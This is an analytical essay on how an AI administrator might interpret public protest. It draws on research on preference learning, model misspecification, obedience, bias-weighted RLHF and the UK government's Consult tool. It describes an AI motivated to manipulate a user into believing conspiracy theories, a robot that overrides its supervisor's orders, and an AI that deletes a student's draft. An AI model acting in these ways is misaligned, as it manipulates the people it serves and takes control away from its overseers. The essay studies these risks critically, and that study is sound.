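### Putting the charge to the test

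Blaming a protest on agitators, like diagnosing dissidents as mentally ill, lets an authority dismiss a complaint without examining it. But the accusation also implies something about who took part, which researchers can check, as they did after the riots in Black neighborhoods of American cities in the 1960s.

Many people explained the riots by what became known as the riffraff theory. According to this theory, only 1 or 2% of Black residents took part. The rioters were supposedly outside agitators or people with few ties to the community, such as criminals, the unemployed, and recent arrivals from the rural South who had failed to adjust to city life. If so, the riots would have been poor evidence of how Black residents in general felt about their treatment.

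The social scientists Nathan Caplan and Jeffery Paige surveyed people in the riot areas of Detroit and Newark after the 1967 riots. In Detroit, about 11% of Black residents aged 15 and over said they had taken part. In Newark, about 45% of Black males between 15 and 35 said they had. The Newark figure covers only the group most likely to riot, but neither result is consistent with rioters being a fringe of 1 or 2%. Their 1968 article in Scientific American, *A Study of Ghetto Rioters*, reported that some of the most familiar explanations of the riots were incorrect.

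The Kerner Commission, which President Lyndon Johnson appointed to investigate the riots, reached a similar conclusion in *Patterns of Disorder*, a chapter of its 1968 report. The typical rioter was a teenager or young adult who had lived in the city all his life. He had dropped out of high school but was somewhat better educated than his Black neighbors, and he was well informed about politics and deeply distrusted it. He was usually underemployed or in a menial job. This fits part of the theory, but many of his neighbors were in the same position.

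The commission also studied 24 disorders in detail and found that each had grown out of accumulating grievances. About 40% of the earlier incidents that had raised tensions involved allegedly abusive or discriminatory police actions. The commission acknowledged that some rioters had deliberately exploited the chaos and that others had been drawn in.

Women made up 39% of the people who told the Detroit survey that they had rioted, but only 10% of those arrested. The police were also more likely to arrest poor and unemployed people than middle-class people for the same offense, so arrest records made the riffraff theory look more accurate than it was. Even an administrator with access to every police database could be misled in the same way, because arrests partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

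The surveys relied on people admitting to crimes, and some may have lied or boasted. Showing that the rioters were ordinary residents does not prove that their complaints were justified, let alone that rioting was a good response, but it does remove one reason for ignoring them.

The administrator could run a similar test by surveying the marchers and comparing them with residents who stayed home. If the landlord had hired a crowd, few of the marchers would live in the district or have used its clinics. Suppose the survey finds that nearly all of them live there and have used the clinics, a result ten times as probable for a genuine protest as for a manufactured one. At an *m* of 20%, this raises the ceiling on the likelihood ratio from 5 to 50, and the highest possible probability of harm from 36% to 85%. A few hundred interviews could be enough to raise these limits, which thousands of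 extra marchers could not change.

### Organizing, persuading and manipulating

Marchers who live in the district may still have been misled, so the AI also needs to know what counts as misleading them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and people's autonomy.

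By this definition, a nurse who hands out the bus timetable and urges her patients to march is persuading them. The landlord manipulates them if he says the hospital charges fees when he knows it doesn't. If he openly pays for coaches, he only makes it cheaper to attend. The nurse's campaign should make the AI take the protest more seriously, because residents who know that the last bus leaves at 4 p.m. are better judges of the merger.

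Cases that mix manipulation with accurate information are harder. The landlord might hand out the same timetable through a patients' group that he secretly funds. Concealing his role is a form of manipulation, but the bus still leaves at 4 p.m. An AI that discounted the protest because he paid for the leaflets would ignore a fact it could check in a minute.

The AI cannot settle such cases just by observing how residents' preferences changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why with two examples in which preferences change in the same way. In the first, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob values being left alone at +10 and seeing the theories at −100. If the AI shows him some, he becomes a believer, who values being left alone at −100 and seeing more theories at +100. In the second, an AI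 trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired, to exercise. She also values being left alone at +10 and the nudge at −100, and once she has been energized, these values change to −100 and +100, just as Bob's did.

The two cases are mathematically identical, but many people would say that the AI should leave Bob alone, and at least some would say that it should nudge Diana. If both judgments are right, any rule based only on the numbers must get one of the cases wrong. Such a rule has the same problem in the district if residents favor the merger in spring and oppose it by autumn, because the nurse and the landlord could each have produced exactly that change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise concludes that an AI must understand the mechanism behind a change of preference before deciding whether to follow it.

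Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. They find that each rule either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. An administrator that dismisses the autumn protest as manipulation is using the rule that it should serve people's initial preferences. This protects residents from the landlord, but it also prevents them from changing the AI's decision after learning something from the nurse.

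Going by people's preferences at each moment has a different drawback, because it gives the AI a reason to change those preferences. Over five rounds, leaving Bob alone is worth 5 × 10 = 50. Showing him conspiracy theories every time is worth −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, so the AI gets him to believe them.

The most cautious of the eight rules allows the AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Under this rule, the AI could not have gone ahead with the merger if a campaign might turn residents against it. That would protect residents from an overconfident administrator, but it would also let the landlord block any merger he could make unpopular.

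Like the landlord, the administrator tries to influence the residents. An administrator that runs the district's health care would write the leaflets about the merger, send the appointment reminders, and decide what appears first on the hospital's website. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy the preferences people express without respecting their agency, because it may have shaped those preferences itself.

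The formula for the ceiling also applies to approval. Suppose residents come to approve of the merger after a year of the AI's messages, and there is a 20% chance that the messages would have won them over even if the merger were bad. Their approval is then at most five times as probable after a good merger as after a bad one, no matter how many of them say they are happy.

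## Protest about something the model leaves out

If the AI administrator's list of what residents care about is incomplete, they can seem to act against their own preferences when they are not. A reasonable objection based on a missing value can look like noise, bias or manipulation because nothing on the list would justify it.

Suppose the administrator scores health policies on survival and savings. It doesn't know how residents weigh one against the other, so it considers every pair of positive weights. Residents also care about dying near home, but a death lowers the survival score by the same amount wherever it happens. The old clinics had a few beds where people could spend their last weeks close to their families, and the regional hospital is two hours away.

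| Option | Survival | Savings | Dying near home (not on the AI's list) | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the clinics into the hospital | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Keep the old clinics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the clinics but staff them through an agency | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The last column gives survival and savings a weight of 1 each and dying near home a weight of 3. With those weights, the merger is worth 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so residents are right to object. But the AI leaves out dying near home and adds only the weights on survival and savings, and that sum is positive for every pair of weights it considers. It can't make sense of the protest by adjusting those weights, so it has to explain the protest through the error model.

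If a large majority objects, random error cannot plausibly explain it at any noise level, so the AI would look for an error that the residents share. Loss aversion or a campaign by the landlord would fit, and the AI could settle on either without ever considering that its own list might leave something out.

Some residents may object mainly because nobody consulted them. Consultation is harder to add to the list, because survival, savings and distance are outcomes of a policy, while consultation is part of how the AI chose it. A merger that residents agreed to and one that the AI imposed could score the same on every outcome, and no improvement to the hospital would address the complaint.

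### Obedience and its price

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game between a human supervisor and a robot. In each round, the supervisor orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. Both want the same reward, a weighted sum of the action's features, as in the table. The supervisor knows the weights but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot knows only the features and has to learn the weights from the orders, whereas the off-switch game takes the machine's uncertainty as given.

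Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot earns, on average, by choosing for itself than by doing as it is told. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. They prove that, with a correct model of the supervisor, a robot that maximizes expected reward never does worse on average than an obedient one. It obeys every order only if the supervisor never makes a mistake. The more often she makes mistakes, the larger the robot's eventual advantage, but the advantage takes longer to build up because her orders are weaker evidence about the weights.

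This is a respectable argument for letting an administrator overrule the public, but it depends on the model being correct. A lemma in the same paper shows what can go wrong. A robot that infers weights and then acts on them will follow an order only if at least one set of weights makes that order the best choice. The paper's example has three actions with two features each, and uses the same scores as the survival and savings scores in the table.

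Allowing negative weights would not help the residents. If they wanted worse survival and higher costs, they would ask for the agency staff, which is worse than the old clinics on both counts. Whatever the weights, the old clinics can at best tie with the other two options. An administrator that considers only positive weights would never act on a demand to keep the clinics, however many residents made it.

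### Too few features or too many

Milli and colleagues simulated robots with the wrong list of features. A robot whose list was missing features obeyed less often than it would have with the correct list, and it could leave its supervisor worse off than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often, because more features allow more ways for an order to make sense, and it still earned more than a robot that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend erring toward a list that is too long.

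They also examine what happens if the robot is wrong about how noisy the orders are. The result depends on how the robot learns. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make the orders most probable and ignores its prior beliefs. In the noisily rational formula, only the ratio of the weights to the noise level (beta) matters, so a robot that assumes twice the true noise infers weights twice as large. This doesn't change its ranking of actions, so it behaves exactly as it would have with the right noise level.

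The Bayes-optimal robot, which combines the orders with its starting beliefs, has no such protection. The noisier it assumes the orders are, the more it relies on those beliefs, just as a high beta made the administrator discount each objection to the merger. So the Bayes-optimal method, though best when the model is correct, can be a worse choice than maximum likelihood when the model is wrong. But maximum likelihood discards any sound knowledge the AI started with. It also doesn't fix a missing feature, because the old clinics still rank below the merger whatever the weights are.

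Maximum-likelihood estimation makes a missing feature easier to detect. A maximum-likelihood robot that has seen only one order will follow it if some weighting of the features makes the ordered action the best choice. (This assumes the weights have an upper limit; otherwise there is no single best estimate.) If the list of features is good, nearly every order should pass that test. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders whether or not they passed, and check for each one whether it would have chosen the same action after fitting its weights to that order alone. If its choice differed from the order too often, the robot concluded that its list was incomplete and kept obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

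An administrator could run this test on its first ten minor decisions, such as opening hours and bus routes. Each decision would need several options. With only two options and weights that can be positive or negative, some weighting will fit almost any answer, so the AI would pass the test even if its list lacked what residents cared about most. The AI can also fail the test when its list is complete, because a careless supervisor will sometimes choose an action that no weighting favors. The AI then obeys when it didn't need to, but that mistake at least leaves people in charge.

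### An unreliable person or an incomplete list

Robots that learn from being pushed have the same problem. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot represents only distance from the table, not distance from people. Because the push also lowered the arm a little, an ordinary learning robot infers that she wants it closer to the table.

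Bobu and colleagues prevent this by having the robot ask how efficient the push was. It calculates the gentlest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount and compares it with the real one:

estimated noise level ∝ (force of the push)² − (force of the gentlest equivalent push)²

(The paper uses the inverse of this quantity, so a high value means the model explains the push well.) Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed straight down. A sideways push wastes effort, so the robot infers a high noise level and learns little or nothing from it.

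In a study with 12 participants, this robot strayed significantly less from the desired behavior than an ordinary one when people corrected something it had no feature for. The two did equally well when people corrected something both robots had a feature for. Participants also reported having to undo fewer wrong lessons, but they did not rate the new robot significantly higher on doing the task as they wanted or on understanding them. Ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the person still doesn't get what she asked for.

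The 2018 paper calls corrections of this kind "irrelevant" and describes the method as "detecting irrationality". But the participants were doing what the experimenters had asked. They seemed irrational only because the robot's list of features left out what they were correcting, such as the angle of a cup they were holding upright.

A longer version of the work, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges the ambiguity. When nothing on the list explains what a person did, the method cannot tell whether the list is incomplete or the model of human error is wrong. The paper suggests different responses for different settings. A robot working jointly with someone might stop and ask what she meant, while one that is assisting her might dismiss the correction and carry on.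 An administrator faces the same choice:

| How the AI explains the misfit | What it does | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The residents' judgment is poor | It keeps the merger and its estimate of what they want | The harm continues, and the AI may give their later objections less weight too |
| Its list lacks something they value | It pauses the merger and asks them what is missing | A good merger starts late, and the list may gain a value that nobody holds |

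When the AI isn't sure which explanation is right, the second mistake is usually easier to repair. A pause is temporary, and the AI can drop a spurious value later, when it finds that the value doesn't help predict anything. But if the merger really does save lives, each month of delay means more deaths. And if a group learned that baffling the AI would stop a policy, it could baffle the AI on purpose.

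### When a wrong explanation fits

An AI cannot choose between these explanations if it never notices the misfit, and standard Bayesian inference can hide the misfit. The method compares only the accounts the AI already has and makes their probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose the AI has two accounts of the residents and considers them equally likely at first. The protest had a probability of one in a million under the first account and one in a billion under the second. After the protest, the AI will be 99.9% sure of the first account, even though the protest was almost impossible under both.

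In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot arm that helps people reach for things. When the arm moved toward a goal that was not on the robot's list, the probability the robot assigned to one of the listed goals quickly rose to nearly 100%. A robot that set its level of help by that probability would have taken control away from the user entirely. To avoid this, an AI has to record how well its best explanation fits the person's behavior, as well as how much better it fits than the others.

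A value missing from the list may also overlap with one that is on it. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping a cup of coffee away from their bodies, and again the robot had no feature for this. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. In the district, people who want to die near home will also tend to complain about the journey to the hospital. An AI with travel time on its list could attribute the whole protest to the journey and put on a free bus. The residents would still be dying two hours from their families, but the AI would have no misfit to investigate.

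Even a value on the list can cause trouble if the AI measures it differently from the way people do. When the same researchers asked participants to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so by its measure they should have lowered the cup to the table immediately. Individual demonstrations looked clumsy to the robot, and it identified the goal clearly only after combining all 12. If the administrator measures survival 30 days after surgery and residents think about how long people live, the residents' choices will look noisy too.

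A longer list makes wrong explanations more common, which complicates the advice from Milli and colleagues. Bobu and colleagues warn that, with a rich enough set of hypotheses, at least one will nearly always fit a single correction, and the robot will mistake any remaining misfit for slight noise. Only a larger and more varied set of corrections can expose the error, so one protest about one merger is unlikely to be enough.

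### Finding out what is missing

When none of its known goals explains what the user is doing, the robot built by Zurek and colleagues gives the user full control. The robot that ignored pushes responded to the same signal in the opposite way. Zurek's robot then asks for demonstrations, learns the new goal from them and adds it to its list. In a study with 11 people, users did better with this robot than with one that kept helping them toward the wrong goal. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot could help with those tasks too. However, it can mistake a very clumsy user attempting a familiar task for someone attempting a new one.

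For an administrator, the equivalent would be to restore the clinics temporarily and ask residents what the merger had taken from them. How it asks matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee and moves the cup past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from her demonstrations whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup level to think about it, so it tells her which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. With 12 participants, this improved what the robot learned, while unguided requests made it slightly worse. Much of the benefit came from knowing what people were attending to, which let the robot give each demonstration the right weight.

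But the robot can ask only about features that are already on its list. In a version with irrelevant objects on the table, the researchers first had a language model shorten the list. They told it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop it when in doubt. This rule is sensible for keeping a robot from asking about irrelevant objects such as forks, but in a district it could remove dying near home from the list, because that affects few households in any one year.

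Closed questions can also distort the answers. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows people two ways of doing a task, tells them which features to focus on, and assumes that their choice depended on those features alone. The robot learns faster this way when people comply. Suppose the AI administrator asked residents to compare two hospital plans and focus on travel time. If they chose one because it kept a bed for the dying in each village, the administrator would record a preference about travel.

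So at least one question has to be open-ended, and the AI needs a way to add the answer to its list. One method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, lets people teach a robot a new feature through a few examples that run from a high value of that feature to a low one. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) gives the example of a person who starts with the robot's arm above a laptop and moves it away. Residents could do the same in words by ranking a death at home, in the village clinic, in the hospital with family present, and in the hospital alone.

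The residents' answers could still be excuses or slogans from the landlord's leaflet. The AI can test a proposed value by looking for cases where that value and the rival explanations predict different behavior. If residents are loss-averse about familiar services, they should also have protested when the district closed its blood-testing center. If they care about dying near home, they should have minded that closure much less, and a revised merger that kept four beds in the old building should calm the protest even though the familiar doctors had gone. If the protest were random error, the AI should expect neither pattern.

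A small set of more trustworthy answers would also help. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that the amount of noise in feedback such as clicks and likes generally can't be determined from that feedback alone, and uses a few clean examples to calibrate the rest. The administrator might interview fifty residents at length after they had visited the hospital and seen the figures. If most of them still objected, and for the same reason, it would be hard to keep treating the crowd as confused. This would not prove that their wish is a value rather than a bias, which behavior alone cannot establish. But few people would call it a mistake to want to die at home, and an AI that had heard this reason could at least ask someone whether it was a value or a bias.

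### What else the residents could have done

Even a model with a complete list of values can misread a choice if it is wrong about what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts. The robot is wrong about her choice set, which is the set of options she was really choosing from.

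Suppose residents block the road to the new hospital. This costs each household $100 in lost pay. The AI believes that they could have called a complaints line instead, at a cost of $5 in time, and that either action had a 10% chance of bringing back the clinics. If the clinics are worth *V* dollars to a household, the AI compares:

- blocking the road: 0.1 × *V* − 100
- calling the complaints line: 0.1 × *V* − 5

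Calling is better than the blockade by $95 whatever the clinics are worth, so no preference on the list can justify the blockade, just as none can justify the order to keep the old clinics. The AI will conclude that the residents are irrational or that they enjoy disruption.

Now suppose that nobody has answered the complaints line for months, and the residents know it. Their only alternative to the blockade was to do nothing, which is worth 0. Blocking the road makes sense only if 0.1 × *V* is more than 100, so the same blockade shows that each household values the clinics at more than $1,000. People with no other channel have to object in costly and disruptive ways, and an AI that wrongly assumes they had other channels will treat the strongest evidence of what they value as bad behavior.

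Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulations. A simulated person showed a robot the best route she could take through a grid containing lava, and the robot misjudged which routes had been open to her. In most cases the misjudgment did no harm. If the robot assumed she had extra routes, but none better than her best real one, it could even do slightly better than with the correct set of routes. The robot did worst when it wrongly assumed she had a route better than any of her real ones and also overlooked some of those. The average loss was then 2.06, about nine times the average when it made only the first mistake, and the largest loss was nearly 25. In the worst cases the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

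A badly run consultation could have the same effect. Suppose the form offers residents a merger with or without a free bus, and nearly everyone picks the merger with the bus. The AI, working from an earlier draft, believes the choice was between the merger with a bus and the old clinics. It concludes that residents prefer the merger to the clinics, when they only took the less bad of the two options they had. If it had assumed all three options were on the form, it would still have been wrong about the clinics, but it would have correctly learned that residents want the bus.

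This is why Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large assumed choice set. For the blockade, though, a large set causes the trouble, because including the imaginary complaints line makes the residents look unreasonable. They also suggest that the robot ask the person which options she had, which suits the district better. The AI could ask the people at the roadblock what they had tried first, and call the complaints line to see whether anyone answers.

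They also point out that the robot should fall back on some safe course of action if it sees a choice it had thought impossible. A blockade would therefore clearly warn an administrator that had never considered one that its model was wrong, but not an administrator that had considered blockades and marked them as unreasonable. The administrator may well run the complaints line too. If it closes the line to save money and doesn't update its model of what residents can do, each later protest will look less reasonable than the one before, because residents will seem to keep passing over an option that no longer exists.

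## Who decides which judgments count as mistakes

An AI administrator needs a standard for what counts as an error before it can dismiss a protest as one. It can't get that standard from people's behavior alone, because distinguishing a preference from a mistake requires a normative assumption. The system's designers can set the standard themselves, or the AI can learn it from cases where somebody already knows the right answer. Another AI can also label people's judgments one by one, or people can say which of their own judgments were mistaken. Whoever supplies the labels strongly influences whether a protest can change the policy.

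### Fixed by designers or learned from examples

Designers who write the error model themselves may pick the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The likely cause is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. But if the designers have told the AI that people overvalue short-term pleasures, it might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

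The researchers tested whether an AI could learn the error model instead. They simulated 12 kinds of people, some short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and had them move around small grids in search of rewards. In the main version, the AI was trained on 7,000 grids labeled with what the person wanted. From these it learned how the person turned wants into actions, then inferred what the person wanted in 1,000 other grids. The table gives the average share of the possible reward that someone would earn by acting on the AI's inferences.

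| Where the error model came from | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Designers assumed that people always choose optimally | 67.0% |
| Designers assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| The AI learned it from grids with known wants | 89.5% |
| The AI learned it without known wants, starting from a model of optimal choice | 86.4% |
| The AI learned it without known wants or a starting model | 2.6% |

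In the bottom row, the AI had no normative assumption and learned almost nothing about what people wanted, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Learning how people plan worked better than assuming it, but the AI had to represent their planning with a neural network, which did this imprecisely. Assuming optimal choice and calculating its consequences exactly beat the learned model for all six kinds of people who made no random errors, including the five with a systematic bias. For some of the people who did make random errors, however, the exact method earned less than 10%. Better networks would reduce this imprecision, but the method would still rely on people having the same bias in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. It would fail for a resident who is too cautious about surgery but too trusting of bus timetables.

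A district has no cases where what residents wanted is known, so the AI would have to learn its error model from someone's judgments about which past changes were good for residents. Suppose the region has records of 200 past changes to health services, 27 of which were followed by protests. Officials and residents agree about 190 of the changes. The other ten all led to protests, and residents call them harmful while officials call them good.

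| Whose verdicts the AI learns from | Protests after harmful changes | Protests after good changes | Likelihood ratio of a protest | Probability that the merger is harmful, after a protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' | 18 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 18 | 67% |
| Officials' | 8 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 8 | 47% |

As before, the AI starts with a 10% probability that the merger causes harm. It restores the clinics if it learned from the residents and keeps the merger if it learned from the officials. The officials' record that the public had been wrong in ten old cases was enough to make the AI keep the merger, even though nobody told it to ignore protests.

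### An AI that scores each judgment for bias

A language model can label far more judgments than any panel of officials. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a paper that Tiffany Horter and colleagues published in May 2026, uses one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of language models on people's choices between answers. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and then reduce the influence of the suspect ones:

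weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (θ − *D*)))

*D* is the bias score, from 0 to 1. The weight falls to one half when *D* reaches the threshold θ, and *k* sets how steeply it falls. The weight replaces 1/beta in the Boltzmann formula, so a low weight is the same as a high noise level.

For the larger of their two datasets, the researchers set *k* to 30 and θ to 0.40. If an administrator scored objections to the clinic merger with the same settings, the number needed to change its decision would vary widely. The last column applies if the residents' errors are independent and nobody speaks up for the merger.

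| Bias score of each objection | Weight | Noise level (beta) | Objections needed to restore the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 21 | 47 |
| 0.6 | 0.0025 | 404 | 889 |

If a language model's estimate increased from 40% to 60%, the number of objections needed would rise from 5 to 889, even though the change in the estimate would seem small.

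To test the method, Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers. One has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. The other has about 30,000 questions covering 30 biases, of which they used 29. They illustrate the idea with a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former student activist. Asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people pick the second. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

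The researchers paired the correct answer to each question with the answer a biased person would give. To imitate a biased public without using real people, they marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a language model on these labels and gave it new questions.

On the larger dataset, the model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. When trained with a fixed weight for every label, it scored only about 1.7%, because it had learned to copy the majority. The method also helped when the biased labels outnumbered the correct ones by five to one. The model then scored 53.5%, against 1.8% with fixed weights. On the smaller dataset it scored 49.2%, against 9 to 10% with fixed weights, but with only 21 test questions, its lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

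The model learned to answer correctly about two-thirds of the time even though three-quarters of the labels were wrong. An administrator with the same ability could find the better policy in a district where most people were mistaken about it.

The method worked only where the scoring model could detect the bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, training with variable weights beat training with fixed weights by more than 80 percentage points. For the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing, the gain was at most one percentage point.

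### A dispute without an answer key

The researchers could calculate all these percentages because they had an answer key. They had also used it before the test to choose *k* and θ, by checking which values best separated correct from biased answers on a set of validation questions. For some biases, the model that scored the larger dataset tended to label the correct answer as the biased one, so the researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find such cases and reverse the scores.

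An administrator has no such key for the clinics. To check its scoring model in the same way, it would need twenty objections already known to be mistaken or sound, and the two sides disagree about which objections are mistaken. If the scoring model had the bias backwards, nobody could tell from the scores. No law settles whether keeping a familiar doctor is worth a longer wait for surgery, the way the law of probability settles the question about Linda. A language model will still produce a score if asked, and the formula will turn it into a weight. In practice, the people who choose the scoring model and write its instructions would decide whose objections count.

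The method also scores the answer a person chose, as well as the situation. On questions with known answers, this helps because people who resist a tempting error keep their full influence. When the researchers scored only the situation, the gain disappeared. But in a political dispute, scoring the answer makes the weight of a person's opinion depend on what that opinion is. If the AI gives objections to the merger a bias score of 0.6 and approvals a score of 0.2, one approval offsets about 400 objections.

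Horter and colleagues see part of this problem. They write that "we run the risk of paternalism" when a language model determines the truth despite people's explicit feedback. Their defense is that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defense for the gambler's fallacy, but a much weaker one for loss aversion, which they also list among the distortions in human feedback. Decades of experiments show that people give extra weight to losses, but not that doing so is a mistake.

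### People's verdicts on themselves

Residents could label their own mistakes. If a marcher withdraws her objection after seeing the hospital's price list, she is correcting a factual belief while keeping her own values, which gives her label an authority that an official's lacks.

However, people can't report errors they don't notice. A resident who notices only half of her good outcomes would sincerely report that the hospital often failed her. Biechy and colleagues withhold people's feedback from the observing AI, partly because an AI that relied on this feedback might reinforce the bias it was trying to detect.

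The result also depends on whom the AI interviews. Suppose 600 residents object to the merger, 400 approve, and 40% of each group would withdraw their opinion if someone went through the facts with them. If the AI interviews only the objectors, 360 objections remain against 400 approvals, and the majority appears to favor the merger. If it interviews everyone, 360 objections remain against 240 approvals. An administrator that asks only protesters to examine their reasons will find mistakes on only one side, even if everyone answers honestly.

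Pressure can also easily produce retractions. If residents got earlier appointments for ticking a box to say they now understood the benefits of the merger, the ticks would show little about what they thought.

### How the British government sorts objections

No government is known to weight citizens' opinions with a bias score, but some already use AI to label what people say. The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some of which receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to help officials read the responses. The government also uses AI to analyze public complaints and letters to ministers, according to the Institute for Government.

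According to *Consult*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record of the tool, a language model first classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then extracts topics from batches of responses, merges similar topics, uses neutral language to reword any that take a side, and assigns the responses to the final topics. In a consultation on the clinics, "people will die two hours from their families" might become "end-of-life care". Officials can edit the results.

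Consult helps determine what people are objecting to, though it does not judge whether they are biased or give anyone less weight. An objection that is placed under the wrong heading, or under none, is easy to dismiss.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the Consult tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials checked the tool's theme labels and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. The tool scored 0.76 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrongly added themes. The officials' corrections made little difference to the ranking of the most common themes.

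The tool and the officials differed most over responses that didn't fit the list of reasons. The tool marked 1,086 responses as "No Reason Given", and the officials marked 723. The tool marked only 47 as "Other", which meant the person gave a reason not on the list, and the officials marked 793. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so the tool had apparently recorded some people who gave an unlisted reason as having given none.

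Not all of these were the tool's mistakes. Some officials used "Other" for negative comments that had no label of their own, and some overlooked a theme that was on the list. The officials later concluded that most of the missing reasons had appeared on a longer list that the tool generated at the start. Those reasons dropped out when the tool condensed the list and the officials edited it, so the tool and the officials shared responsibility.

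Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger test on a more contentious subject, the reform of health and disability benefits. In this test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The tool scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concludes that the tool's labels matched the reviewers' labels more closely than the reviewers' labels matched each other.

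The design of the test favored that result. Reviewers saw the tool's labels and changed any they disagreed with, typically taking 19 seconds, so a reviewer who changed nothing would have given the tool a perfect score. The tool could differ from a reviewer only where that reviewer made changes, while two reviewers could differ where either of them did. If two reviewers each left 73% of responses alone, choosing independently which ones to change, they would both leave only about 53% alone. In an earlier, smaller test, according to DSIT, two policy advisers identified the themes themselves. They matched a senior adviser's labels 70 to 73% of the time, and the tool matched them 62% of the time.

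The Incubator accepts that no label is objectively correct, so it measured agreement rather than truth. It also compared respondents who reported a disability with those who did not, a check that an AI administrator ought to copy. The two groups' scores were almost identical (0.819 and 0.815), and reviewers found a reason missing from the list in about 4.4% of responses from each group. The tool's errors at least did not fall more heavily on disabled people, which matters in a consultation about their benefits.

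Neither evaluation asked respondents whether the labels matched what they meant, or checked whether anyone acted on their objections. Both treated the ranking of themes as the main result, and the benefits evaluation ranked only themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses. This is reasonable for a summary, but it would hide a rare, serious objection, such as wanting to die near home. There is no procedure for appealing against a label because, according to DSIT, the tool makes no decisions. That explanation would no longer hold if an administrator fed the same labels straight into its estimate of what residents want.

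The Incubator for AI is testing Consult on a few live consultations and plans to roll it out more widely in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The Scottish officials wanted to stop checking every response once they trusted the tool enough, and the savings the government hopes for probably depend on doing so.

### Sluggish schizophrenia

Soviet officials had a diagnostic label that let them treat almost any objection as a symptom. After Stalin's death, Soviet leaders grew less comfortable with open repression and began to confine dissidents in psychiatric hospitals instead of labor camps. *Abuses of Law and Psychiatry in China* points out that this had the further advantage of making the dissidents and their causes look "crazy". *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (van Voren, 2021) reports that psychiatrists forcibly hospitalized thousands of dissenters,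 and that their main diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia".

The diagnosis came from the Moscow school of Andrei Snezhnevsky, which defined schizophrenia broadly while Western psychiatrists were narrowing the term to the most severe cases. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* describes the sluggish form as an illness that progresses weakly, lacks the striking symptoms of psychosis, and often shows only in indirect signs and minor personality changes. This loose definition let psychiatrists declare critics of the state legally incompetent.

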